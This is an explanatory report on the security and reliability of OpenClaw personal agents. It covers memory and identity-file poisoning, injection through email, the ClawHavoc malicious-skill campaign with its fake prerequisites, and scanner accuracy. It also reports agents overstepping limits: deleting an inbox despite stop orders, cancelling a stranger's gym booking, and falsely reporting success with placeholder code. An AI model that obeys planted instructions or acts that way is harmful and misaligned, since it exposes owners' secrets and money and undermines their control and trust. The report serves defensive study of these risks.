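Shapira and colleagues have since conceded much of this. In a later version of their paper, they explain that they gave the agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and did not follow OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of its chats. Shapira (2026) writes on the project's website that the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", so an agent that obeyed a stranger was partly following its instructions.

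Steinberger's reply is convincing about most of the attacks on Discord, such as the impersonation and the demands for apology, because a household that lets only one person message its agent would not face them. It is less convincing about the settings. The agents had some isolation, since each ran on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files. And by the time he published the reply, OpenClaw had started running shell commands without confirmation by default, though it did not by default grant the administrator rights that some of the agents had.

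The results that involve email also still apply under OpenClaw's rule of one trusted person per agent. The rule limits who may give the agent orders, but the agent still reads what other people write, and anyone can write to a mailbox. Both the secret and the large attachments arrived by email. The false report that the secret was gone did not require an attacker.

### Changes that outlast the attack

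A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded one agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document stayed on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded to check the constitution, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with other agents without being asked.

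This agent used Kimi K2.5. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same model did not act on any of the 50 public web posts, which were on the same GitHub service as the constitution. The results probably differed because the agent had adopted the constitution as its own rules, while in the experiment the model was only reading a page for reference.

This kind of attack is possible because the agent can edit its own persistent files, including its operating instructions. Once a sentence from a stranger's email is in MEMORY.md, it no longer looks like part of an email and may read like something the agent learned from its operator. Deleting the email doesn't remove the sentence from the file. By default, the gateway also wakes the agent every half hour to follow a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, so an instruction planted there could take effect without anyone sending a message.

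Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what such changes can do. They divide persistent state into three parts:

- **Capability:** the agent's skills, including any scripts they contain.
- **Identity:** the files that describe the agent, its rules and its owner (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md).
- **Knowledge:** the facts and habits recorded in MEMORY.md.

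Researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini connected to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe, which was in test mode so no real money moved. In six of their 12 scenarios, the agent leaked access keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it did damage that was hard to undo, by cancelling subscriptions, refunding customers, giving an attacker access to a cloud account, ending a contract by email, deleting its own workspace or permanently deleting emails.

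The researchers first altered the agent's state and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that could trigger the harm. In one case, they had the agent record that it regularly refunded customers. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", it issued the refunds without checking. In another, they recorded a stranger's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded access keys there. They ran 88 cases, including 12 in which they had altered nothing, five times on each of four models. They counted an attack as a failure if the agent asked for confirmation.

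| Model | Nothing altered | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

The agents seldom questioned what they were saving. Three of the models wrote at least 98 per cent of the false memories to MEMORY.md, and Opus 4.6 wrote 75 per cent. Attackers could also use malicious skills. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's text in only 3.3 per cent of cases, but it ran harmful scripts every time. Models mostly ran these scripts without reading them, so better judgement about text did not prevent the attacks.

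Wang, Tu and colleagues' study is strong evidence of what altered files can do, but weaker evidence of how easily an outsider can alter them. These rates don't measure the chance that a hostile email will succeed, because the researchers sent the false memories and identities over Telegram, the operator's own channel. A stranger would first have to get the same text saved from an email or a web page, which Zhao and colleagues' results suggest is much harder. Half the knowledge cases also planted false information within a single conversation, so they did not test whether it lasted.

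The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to altered files. Without a defence, the average success rate across the three kinds of attack was 87.7 per cent. Adding warnings to MEMORY.md, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, lowered it to 49.6 per cent, and adding safety principles to AGENTS.md lowered it to 59.9 per cent.

The most effective defence was GuardianClaw, a skill that makes the agent work through a checklist before it acts. It cut the success rate of attacks that altered the agent's knowledge to 17.5 per cent, and of those that altered its identity to 9.2 per cent. Attacks that altered its skills still succeeded in 63.8 per cent of cases, because a script can do damage without the model processing it. GuardianClaw also had little effect unless the harness loaded it at the start of a session.

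Finally, Wang, Tu and colleagues told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Averaged over the four models, the agent then saved 5 per cent of malicious changes, down from 87 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 97 per cent, which fits the best case, not the average.) The agent also saved only about 6 per cent of harmless updates, such as changes to a contact's details, down from 100 per cent. The researchers see this as a conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the owner can approve harmless updates when asked. But an owner who receives many requests may stop reading them.

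### OpenClaw compared with its variants

Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw, which differ in how readily they carry out dangerous commands. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six products on the same 205 cases. These cover 13 stages of a typical break-in, from exploring a machine to stealing passwords, sending data out and destroying files.

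| Product | What it is | Attacks that succeeded, out of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent's desktop version, controlled through WeChat | 113 |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI's version, installed with one click | 102 |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot's hosted version | 84 |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine's hosted version | 61 |
| OpenClaw | The original, with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax's hosted version | 33 |

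The products ran different models, so the table does not show which harness resists attacks best. But 50 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw when it ran Kimi K2.5, compared with 84 against KimiClaw, which uses the same model. That difference probably comes from the harness and the permissions it gives the model.

The totals also count requests that an owner might reasonably make. All 14 attempts to gather basic information succeeded against KimiClaw, and a typical one displayed the machine's network address. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that such commands are dangerous because attackers use them to prepare later steps. They are right, but an agent that refused these commands would be useless for fixing a home network.

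QClaw's results are more worrying because 12 of 14 attempts to obtain passwords and keys succeeded, as did 12 of 15 attempts to send data out. Tencent aims QClaw at people with no technical knowledge, who are the least likely to notice a malicious command.

In most of the cases, the agent received a risky command directly, not hidden in an email. The cases therefore show more about what an agent might do after an injection fools it than about how often injections succeed.

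### Better models and tighter limits

The models in these experiments date from early 2026 or before, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to someone who installs OpenClaw with a newer one. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is a study of people's reports and did not test models, so it does not show how newer ones fare. The researchers started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described specific concerns. Common concerns were weak access control, exposed secrets, injection and unsafe execution. The researchers did not confirm that each report described a flaw an attacker could use.

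AI labs test newer models against injection. Zhao and colleagues mention Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers attackers who adapt to the model's responses and a largely private benchmark built from a competition with 1.8 million attempted attacks. Those results can show that a model has become harder to fool, but they would not necessarily reveal a fault in someone else's harness, such as OpenClaw's labelling of group messages.

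Eykholt and colleagues argue that careful engineering would not remove the weakness, which they call "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user". On this view, an agent that can do anything its operator can will also do it for an attacker whose text it mistakes for the operator's. When they tested two proprietary agents, they found weaknesses similar to those in open-source ones, so closed code and formal reviews had not solved the problem. They add that a hidden instruction could in theory make OpenClaw change its own settings or code and switch off its protections, because its main session runs outside a sandbox by default.

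*Agents of Chaos* similarly concludes that nothing can guarantee a model will tell instructions from data if both arrive as the same kind of tokens. Wang, Tu and colleagues also call the problem structural, because altering an agent's files made every model they tested more dangerous.

In their own results, though, altered knowledge led to harm in 89 per cent of cases with Sonnet 4.5 and 44 per cent with Opus 4.6. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one of 50 hostile emails worked against Opus 4.6 and ten worked against GPT-5.3-Codex. A better model can make successful attacks much rarer, but no model can rule them out. Skill at coding or planning does not by itself make a model resistant, however. Only three of the same emails worked against Kimi K2.5, and three against GLM-5, compared with the ten that worked against GPT-5.3-Codex.

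Limits on access are the stronger protection when set correctly, because they do not depend on the model recognising an attack. Setting them correctly can be hard for a household. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence, so an operator can weaken a protection without realising it.

Limits also interfere with some jobs more than others. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, and without that ability it could not have passed on the family's calendar. The agent that moved the dentist's appointment had to read a stranger's email, look at a private calendar and write to other people. Its operator could restrict whom it writes to and check each message before it is sent, but the agent could not do the job without all three abilities.

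## Malicious add-ons in the skill registry

Besides emailing instructions to an agent, an attacker can publish them as a skill and wait for people to install it.

### How a skill reaches the agent

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Li and colleagues write that nobody had to review the code. A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md.

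*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows a skill from its author to the agent that uses it. People often choose skills by download counts and ratings, while an agent chooses by comparing the task with the author's description of the skill. Attackers can influence both choices. In early 2026, automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and posted good reviews, and one such skill reached the top of its category. The security company Cisco found that the most popular community skill on one large marketplace stole passwords and keys while doing the job it advertised.

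Installing a skill copies its folder to the operator's machine. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill. The model opens a skill's full instructions when the skill seems to fit the task, and those instructions may point it to other files or a script. It normally receives only the script's output, so it can act on the result without having seen the code.

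The operator approves a skill once, and the common standard for skills does not tie that approval to a particular version. If the author later adds something harmful, the approval still applies. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the standard does not require a harness to enforce the list. Some skills also send the agent to instructions on outside websites, which can change at any time. Researchers at Air Security found such references in 17,822 of 142,836 published skills.

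A malicious software package usually does its damage through code that runs when someone installs the package or another program loads it. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a malicious skill acts later, while the agent is working on a task. Reading passwords can then look like logging in, and running an unknown program can look like setting up a helper. The attack in one skill, google-workspace, needed only a few lines of English in a "Prerequisites" section, which instructed the agent to download and run a program called openclaw-agent.

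Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills. They found 84.2 per cent of these features in SKILL.md files and only 8.5 per cent in scripts. Some of the features in SKILL.md must have been typed commands, not ordinary sentences, because the researchers counted 159 cases of downloading and running outside code, and all the other files together held only 100 harmful features of any kind.

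### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first wave of malicious skills, at least 14 of them, appeared on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to Secure Blink. The project was changing its name that week, and *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, lists the resulting confusion among the conditions that made OpenClaw a target. By 1 February, attackers had published more than 230 malicious packages on ClawHub and GitHub.

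The skills were disguised as useful tools, with names such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro. Their instructions required the operator to install something else first, and this prerequisite was the malicious part. On a Mac, it led to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal. On Windows, it led to a password-protected program, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Either a person or an agent with shell access could follow these steps.

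The Mac command installed Atomic Stealer, malware that copies passwords and other secrets. Across the campaign, the malware took passwords saved in browsers, access keys for AI models, keys for logging in to other computers, and cryptocurrency wallets. Some skills also created a scheduled job that kept contacting the attackers after the owner removed the skill.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, uncovered the campaign by auditing all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with his OpenClaw agent, Alex. They identified 341 as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. Koi named this group ClawHavoc and published its findings on 1 February. Within two days, Steinberger had added a way for users to report skills.

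By 5 February, Antiy had traced 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. VPN Central reported that many of the skills stayed available after the first removals, some with thousands of downloads. Download counts do not show how many people or agents followed the instructions. ClawHub has since removed the early skills or marked them as malicious, but Unit 42 found that one of the attackers' servers was still in use more than three months later.

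### Conflicting counts

Several organisations counted malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi (2026) kept scanning as the registry grew. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), by the security company Snyk, gives a much lower number than Koi's. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) quote a March estimate from Cisco.

| Date (2026) | Auditor | Method | Malicious skills | Share of skills examined |
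|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | Audit of every skill on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| 5 February | Antiy | Skills traced to 12 publisher accounts | 1,184 | No total given |
| 16 February | Koi | Continued scans of the growing registry | 824 of more than 10,700 | At most 7.7% |
| March | Cisco | An estimate for ClawHavoc, quoted by Ou and colleagues | Over 800 | "Roughly 20%" |
| Published in May | Snyk | Automated scan, with some flagged skills checked by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |

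Li and colleagues present 1,184 as the total investigators reached as they widened their work, but that count, from Antiy, is 11 days older than Koi's count of 824. The two companies probably counted different things. Antiy started from the publishers' accounts, so its total may include copies or skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

Cisco's percentage doesn't fit the size of the registry. Eight hundred skills would be a fifth of about 4,000, but ClawHub already had more than 10,700 the month before. Snyk's figure is low partly because its researchers counted only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

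Koi's second count of malicious skills, 824, was more than double its first, but their share of the registry fell because the registry had nearly quadrupled in size. If the 824 include skills that ClawHub had already removed, the malicious share of the skills available at any one time was even lower.

### How common malicious skills are

Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills to test detection tools. They started from published warnings, looked for other skills by the same authors, and recovered deleted ones from old versions of the files. Two researchers then checked each skill. Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3 per cent) contained a fake prerequisite, 569 came from two accounts, and 247 targeted cryptocurrency.

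Only 12 of the 703 skills tried to take control of the agent itself. One, called project-init, set the attacker's code to run at the start of every later session, even if the owner never used the skill again. Another tried to rewrite the agent's purpose so that the agent would collect other agents' instructions and spread the attack to those agents.

This collection cannot show how common malicious skills are, because every search began with a known case. It also favours large, repetitive campaigns, which are easier to notice than a single careful attack.

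Liu and colleagues instead took a census, copying 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public GitHub pages, mostly for coding agents. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. They then ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and watched what it did for up to 60 seconds per run. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 762 cases, and two reviewers confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the full collection. One publisher imitating well-known brands had published more than half of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

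Koi's first rate is about 75 times higher than this, most likely because the two studies covered different registries. ClawHub was small, new and fashionable, so a single campaign could account for nearly an eighth of it. The same 341 skills would have been only 0.35 per cent of the census. Liu and colleagues also collected their data in January, when ClawHavoc had barely begun.

The census also required stronger proof. A skill that relies on a person pasting in a command may do nothing in a container with no one there to do it, so Liu and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9 per cent to be missed attacks, which suggests about 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 per cent of those reviewed contained something set to run only under conditions the test had not met. That does not prove bad intent, but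 if all such skills among the unconfirmed candidates were attacks, the total would be about 4,000, or 4 per cent of the census.

A broader search also found a low rate of malicious skills. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in Wild-Skills-150K, a collection from seven registries including ClawHub, and researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. That is about 0.3 per cent if the collection contains roughly 150,000 skills, as its name suggests.

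Attackers were active among the cryptocurrency tools on ClawHub in the first days of February, so a person looking for one then was probably far more likely to encounter malware than any of these averages suggest.

### What ClawHub's listings reveal

Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86 per cent of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment, so a household choosing one of these has few signs that other people have tried it. Yet 85.06 per cent of the 64,324 skills they could read contained evidence of at least one privileged capability. The most common were running shell commands (58.08 per cent) and using the network (57.06 per cent).

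"Evidence" here means that the text matched a pattern, such as a web address or a block of shell commands. A harmless weather skill could match too, so 85.06 per cent is the share of skills that might need a closer look, not the share that are dangerous. Skills without feedback matched fewer capabilities on average, 2.32 of the 12 that Xiong and Zhang looked for, compared with 2.92 for skills with at least one comment.

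ClawHub also became harder for outsiders to check between March and June, when the public archive of skill files went offline and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

The listings show results from three automated scanners. One uses a language model, one applies fixed rules to the files, and the third is VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus products. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38 per cent) of the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

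To see which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang compared them with human judgement. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that a scanner does flag:

sensitivity = correctly flagged / (correctly flagged + missed)

Suppose 20 of 100 skills deserve a flag, and a scanner flags 15 skills, 12 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and the eight skills it missed look clean. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 12/15, or 80 per cent. A scanner could reach 100 per cent sensitivity by flagging every skill, but its precision would then be only 20 per cent.

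| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Acceptable skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 74.84% | 4.62% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 15.46% |

These rates come from only 276 skills, because Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files the scanners had examined and their archive ended in March. Two people labelled 180 of the skills, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 276. These skills had not changed since March, so they may differ from the rest of the registry.

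A human flag also meant only that a skill raised a concern worth reviewing, such as one about privacy or money. VirusTotal looks for malware, so it would be expected to miss many of these skills. Even so, a clean result from all three scanners offered limited reassurance, because the human reviewers would have flagged about 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner flagged.

### Screening and false alarms

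ClawHub added VirusTotal scanning after ClawHavoc. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that an AI tool called Code Insight analyses skills VirusTotal has not seen before. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a harmless one has become malicious.

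OpenClaw's maintainers described scanning as one layer of defence and "not a silver bullet". Their announcement also named Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, as the project's lead security adviser. ClawHub later added its own scanner, ClawScan. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does.

In Xiong and Zhang's data, the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious, about a third of the registry, and only one malicious, though ClawHub may already have removed others it considered malicious. Users who see warnings on about a third of skills may start to ignore them.

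False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. Suppose 16 of 10,000 skills are malicious, the rate in Liu and colleagues' census. If the language-model scanner detected malware as well as it detected the concerns in Xiong and Zhang's test, it would catch about 10 of the 16 but also wrongly flag nearly 1,900 harmless skills.

Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in other tools. They tested them on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated themselves, and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed were harmless. Among the tools built specifically to check skills, one from the software company Sentry caught the most malicious skills, 98.4 per cent, but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 21.6 per cent of the malicious ones.

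VirusTotal did much better on the 703 real attacks, catching 87.9 per cent, because most of them delivered malware. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole passwords or keys directly. It raised four false alarms, but that count is biased in its favour. Guo and colleagues treated the popular skills as harmless partly because they had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

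Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit, and the other had no verdict.

Two others made money without installing malware. A skill called money-radar gave financial advice using links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommended products after people had installed it. Another, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price. A malware scanner has little to detect in such schemes, because the harm comes from the agent serving someone else's interests instead of its user's. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

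### Incidents since June 2026

In June, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and OpenClaw agents into running malicious installation steps. Ou and colleagues treat DeepSeek-Claw as separate from ClawHavoc.

The same month, researchers at Air Security got a test skill past every scanner applied to it and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. They had advertised the skill on Instagram to people without technical jobs. The result suggests that attackers can reach ordinary users without waiting for them to search a registry.

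The largest reported campaign ran throughout July on skills.sh, another catalogue of skills. The malicious skill had more than 1.7 million recorded installations and collected login keys and cloud passwords, mainly from programmers' computers and the automated systems that build their software. The number of victims may be much lower, because Li, Wu and colleagues report that the campaign inflated popularity figures.

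The platforms hosting that skill removed it within 12 hours of learning about it. Copies remained on other sites and on the machines of people who had already installed it. The standard for skills includes no way to notify those machines when a registry withdraws a skill, so their agents could keep using it until the owners deleted it.

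## Mistakes agents make without an attacker

An agent can delete its owner's email by mistake, without a malicious skill or any other attack. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* that a chatbot that misreads a request only gives a poor answer, while an agent may open private files, use up a paid allowance or permanently delete work, often before the user sees anything. The damage depends largely on what the operator has let the agent access, as it does when an attacker deceives the agent.

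### The instruction that disappeared

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun clearing out her inbox. She had tried the same job on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

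Yue blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. Her test inbox was much smaller, so weeks of successful trials had not exposed the problem.

Yue posted screenshots of what followed, which Willison reproduced and described. One of the agent's commands included the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of mail to keep. Between 6.00 and 6.03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands until she ran to her Mac mini and killed every process it was using.

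Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message from the agent stating that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, which is probably the most accurate account. Archiving only moves a message out of the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of it unless the agent had also emptied the trash.

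It is less clear why her messages failed to stop it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there are no public logs of the session, and that OpenClaw's documentation lists plain phrases, such as "stop", that interrupt an agent. The gateway handles one run at a time in each conversation, so if it did not recognise Yue's longer messages as stop commands, they may have queued behind the run she was trying to end. This is a guess, and the explanation about compaction is also partly a guess, because it rests on Yue's word.

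The agent later told Yue, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is poor evidence of whether the summary had kept the instruction, though it seems to contradict her explanation. Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the model could have agreed with her either way.

She called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her order to wait was a chat message, so it worked only while the model still had it in context and followed it. If she had given the agent permission to read mail but not to change it, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

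### Vague requests and unrequested actions

An agent can also follow a request to the letter and still misunderstand it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a person asks for help organising old email, and the agent decides that much of it has expired and deletes those messages without checking. A human assistant might make the same mistake, but somebody would probably notice after a few messages, whereas an agent can delete thousands with one command. Zheng and colleagues also cite an early audit of OpenClaw in which the agent passed 58.9 per cent of the tests overall but scored zero on the section about misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions.

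Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, found that his agent had put him on a dating site. He had told it to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, "and other platforms", according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026). The agent joined MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their owners, and was soon screening potential dates. It wrote in his profile that Luo would "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights", according to The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans*.

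Luo was looking for love, but he told AFP that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically", as The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports. He had no matches when AFP spoke to him. Since his instruction arguably covered MoltMatch, the agent may not have disobeyed him. But it treated advertising for a partner like joining a forum, even though the consequences are very different. Luo could delete the profile, but he couldn't undo what other people had already read or copied.

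Sometimes an agent's mistake harms a stranger. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that was trying to get its user into a gym session. It found that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, and reported, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Only the gym, not the user, could give that person their place back.

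### Loops, bills and false reports of success

When a tool fails, the model receives the error message and chooses what to do next. It may try the same thing again, as AutoGPT was known for doing in 2023. Every attempt costs money because the harness sends the whole context again, including the record of earlier failures. For example, if the context starts at 20,000 tokens and each attempt adds 1,000, then 50 attempts send about 2.2 million tokens. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, but the bill still grows if the agent keeps retrying overnight.

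Zheng and colleagues describe a simple question that should have taken a few hundred tokens to answer. The model instead fetched the same file over and over, used millions of tokens, and ran up a bill of several hundred dollars. Costs can also build up when nothing goes wrong. One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues discovered that every half hour, 48 times a day, the agent woke up and used Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced model, to check whether anything was scheduled. A provider might refund such a bill, but only as a favour, because it did the work it charged for.

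False reports of success are harder to notice. Another user in the same study wrote that free models "don't always fail loudly" and would "quietly ship you a stub and move on". A stub is placeholder code that does nothing. If an agent says it has moved a dentist's appointment when it has only changed the calendar, the mistake is easy to fix that afternoon but much harder on the day of the appointment. As an agent manages more accounts, its owner has to trust more of its reports without checking them.

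### How small error rates add up

A former OpenAI engineer, Shyamal Anadkat, told Goldman that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". A simple calculation illustrates the point. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the whole task fails when any step fails, then:

P(success) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and n = 20, an agent would finish about 36 per cent of tasks. Raising p to 0.99 would increase that to 82 per cent. To finish 90 per cent, the agent would need to get about 99.5 per cent of its steps right.

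This illustration assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. With real agents, an early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it, but an agent that notices an error can often repair it. If the agent in the example caught and fixed half its mistakes, it would finish about 60 per cent of tasks. Bret Greenstein, an AI executive at a consulting firm, told Goldman that his agent had arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it, and then let him know. Many steps in that errand could have gone wrong without ruining it.

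### Tests on everyday tasks

On 24 November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a test of how reliably agents do everyday work. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported the results in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, for the technology publication The Deep View. The first edition covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) expanded the test in December to 19 models and 84,600 attempts.

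The researchers grouped more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share, then wrote 100 tasks based on the most common kinds, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. A typical task gave the agent a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Some folders also held phishing emails. Each model ran in OpenClaw and four other harnesses, except for one model that ran in only four of the five. The models ran at up to three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at every task. For 90 of the tasks, another model graded the result against a list of requirements, and the agent had to meet all of them to pass.

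| | All models | GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that passed | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Passed at least once in three attempts | 59.9% | 75.1% |
| Passed all three attempts | 26.5% | 48.8% |

The last two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the same three attempts at each task. The model passed 75 per cent of tasks at least once and 49 per cent all three times. Rubio-Licht mistakenly describes this as a fall in accuracy when the test was repeated. If each attempt had a separate 62.5 per cent chance of success, the model would pass at least once about 95 per cent of the time and all three times about 24 per cent of the time. The real figures are much closer together because the attempts are far from independent. The model passes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, so trying again helps less than one might expect.

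The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness across the whole range. Average scores for the five harnesses ranged from 42.2 to 44.7 per cent, with OpenClaw in the middle at 43.0. The foundation led the research, so OpenClaw's middling score is some reassurance that the test did not favour its own product. A higher price did not guarantee better work. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4 per cent of attempts at about 19 cents each, while GPT-6 Astra cost $1.10.

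Some failed attempts still produced a useful answer. In one task, the agent had to pick a restaurant that suited a group's budget, diets and travel times, and name the files that settled the choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met every requirement in only 220. Another 518 failed only because the answer did not name the right files. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, sees such cases as evidence that agents find information and then fail to use it in the answer. Rubio-Licht reports that in 51 per cent of failures the agent left something out, and that in 87 per cent of those cases it had already collected the information.

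The safety results are more troubling but less certain. Among attempts that got everything else right, 11.2 per cent broke a safety requirement, so a correct-looking result could still contain a harmful step. But the grader was sometimes too strict. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes but only 10 of the 17 safety failures. A safety failure could also be an omission, such as a day plan that left out the school pickup.

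### What users reported

Ma and colleagues studied what people said about living with an agent, rather than the finished work that ShellBench measures. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. A language model picked out first-person accounts. GPT-5 mini then labelled the value at stake in each, such as independence or affordability, and recorded whether the agent had supported that value ("met") or undermined or threatened it ("not met"). This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also described a result for the user.

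In those 44,767 posts, the value was met 56.2 per cent of the time, but the rate depended heavily on what kind of result the person described:

| What the post described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
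| Harm, or a clear risk of it | 1,026 | 10.7% |

People mostly liked what their agents delivered but were unhappy with what it took to run them. Posts in the risk row mostly described access the writer had granted and was worried about, so the figure doesn't mean that about 900 people suffered damage. Reddit users aren't typical of all users, and one person could write many posts. Six people checked the labels on 400 posts and mostly agreed with them, but they could see the model's answers as they checked, which tends to inflate agreement.

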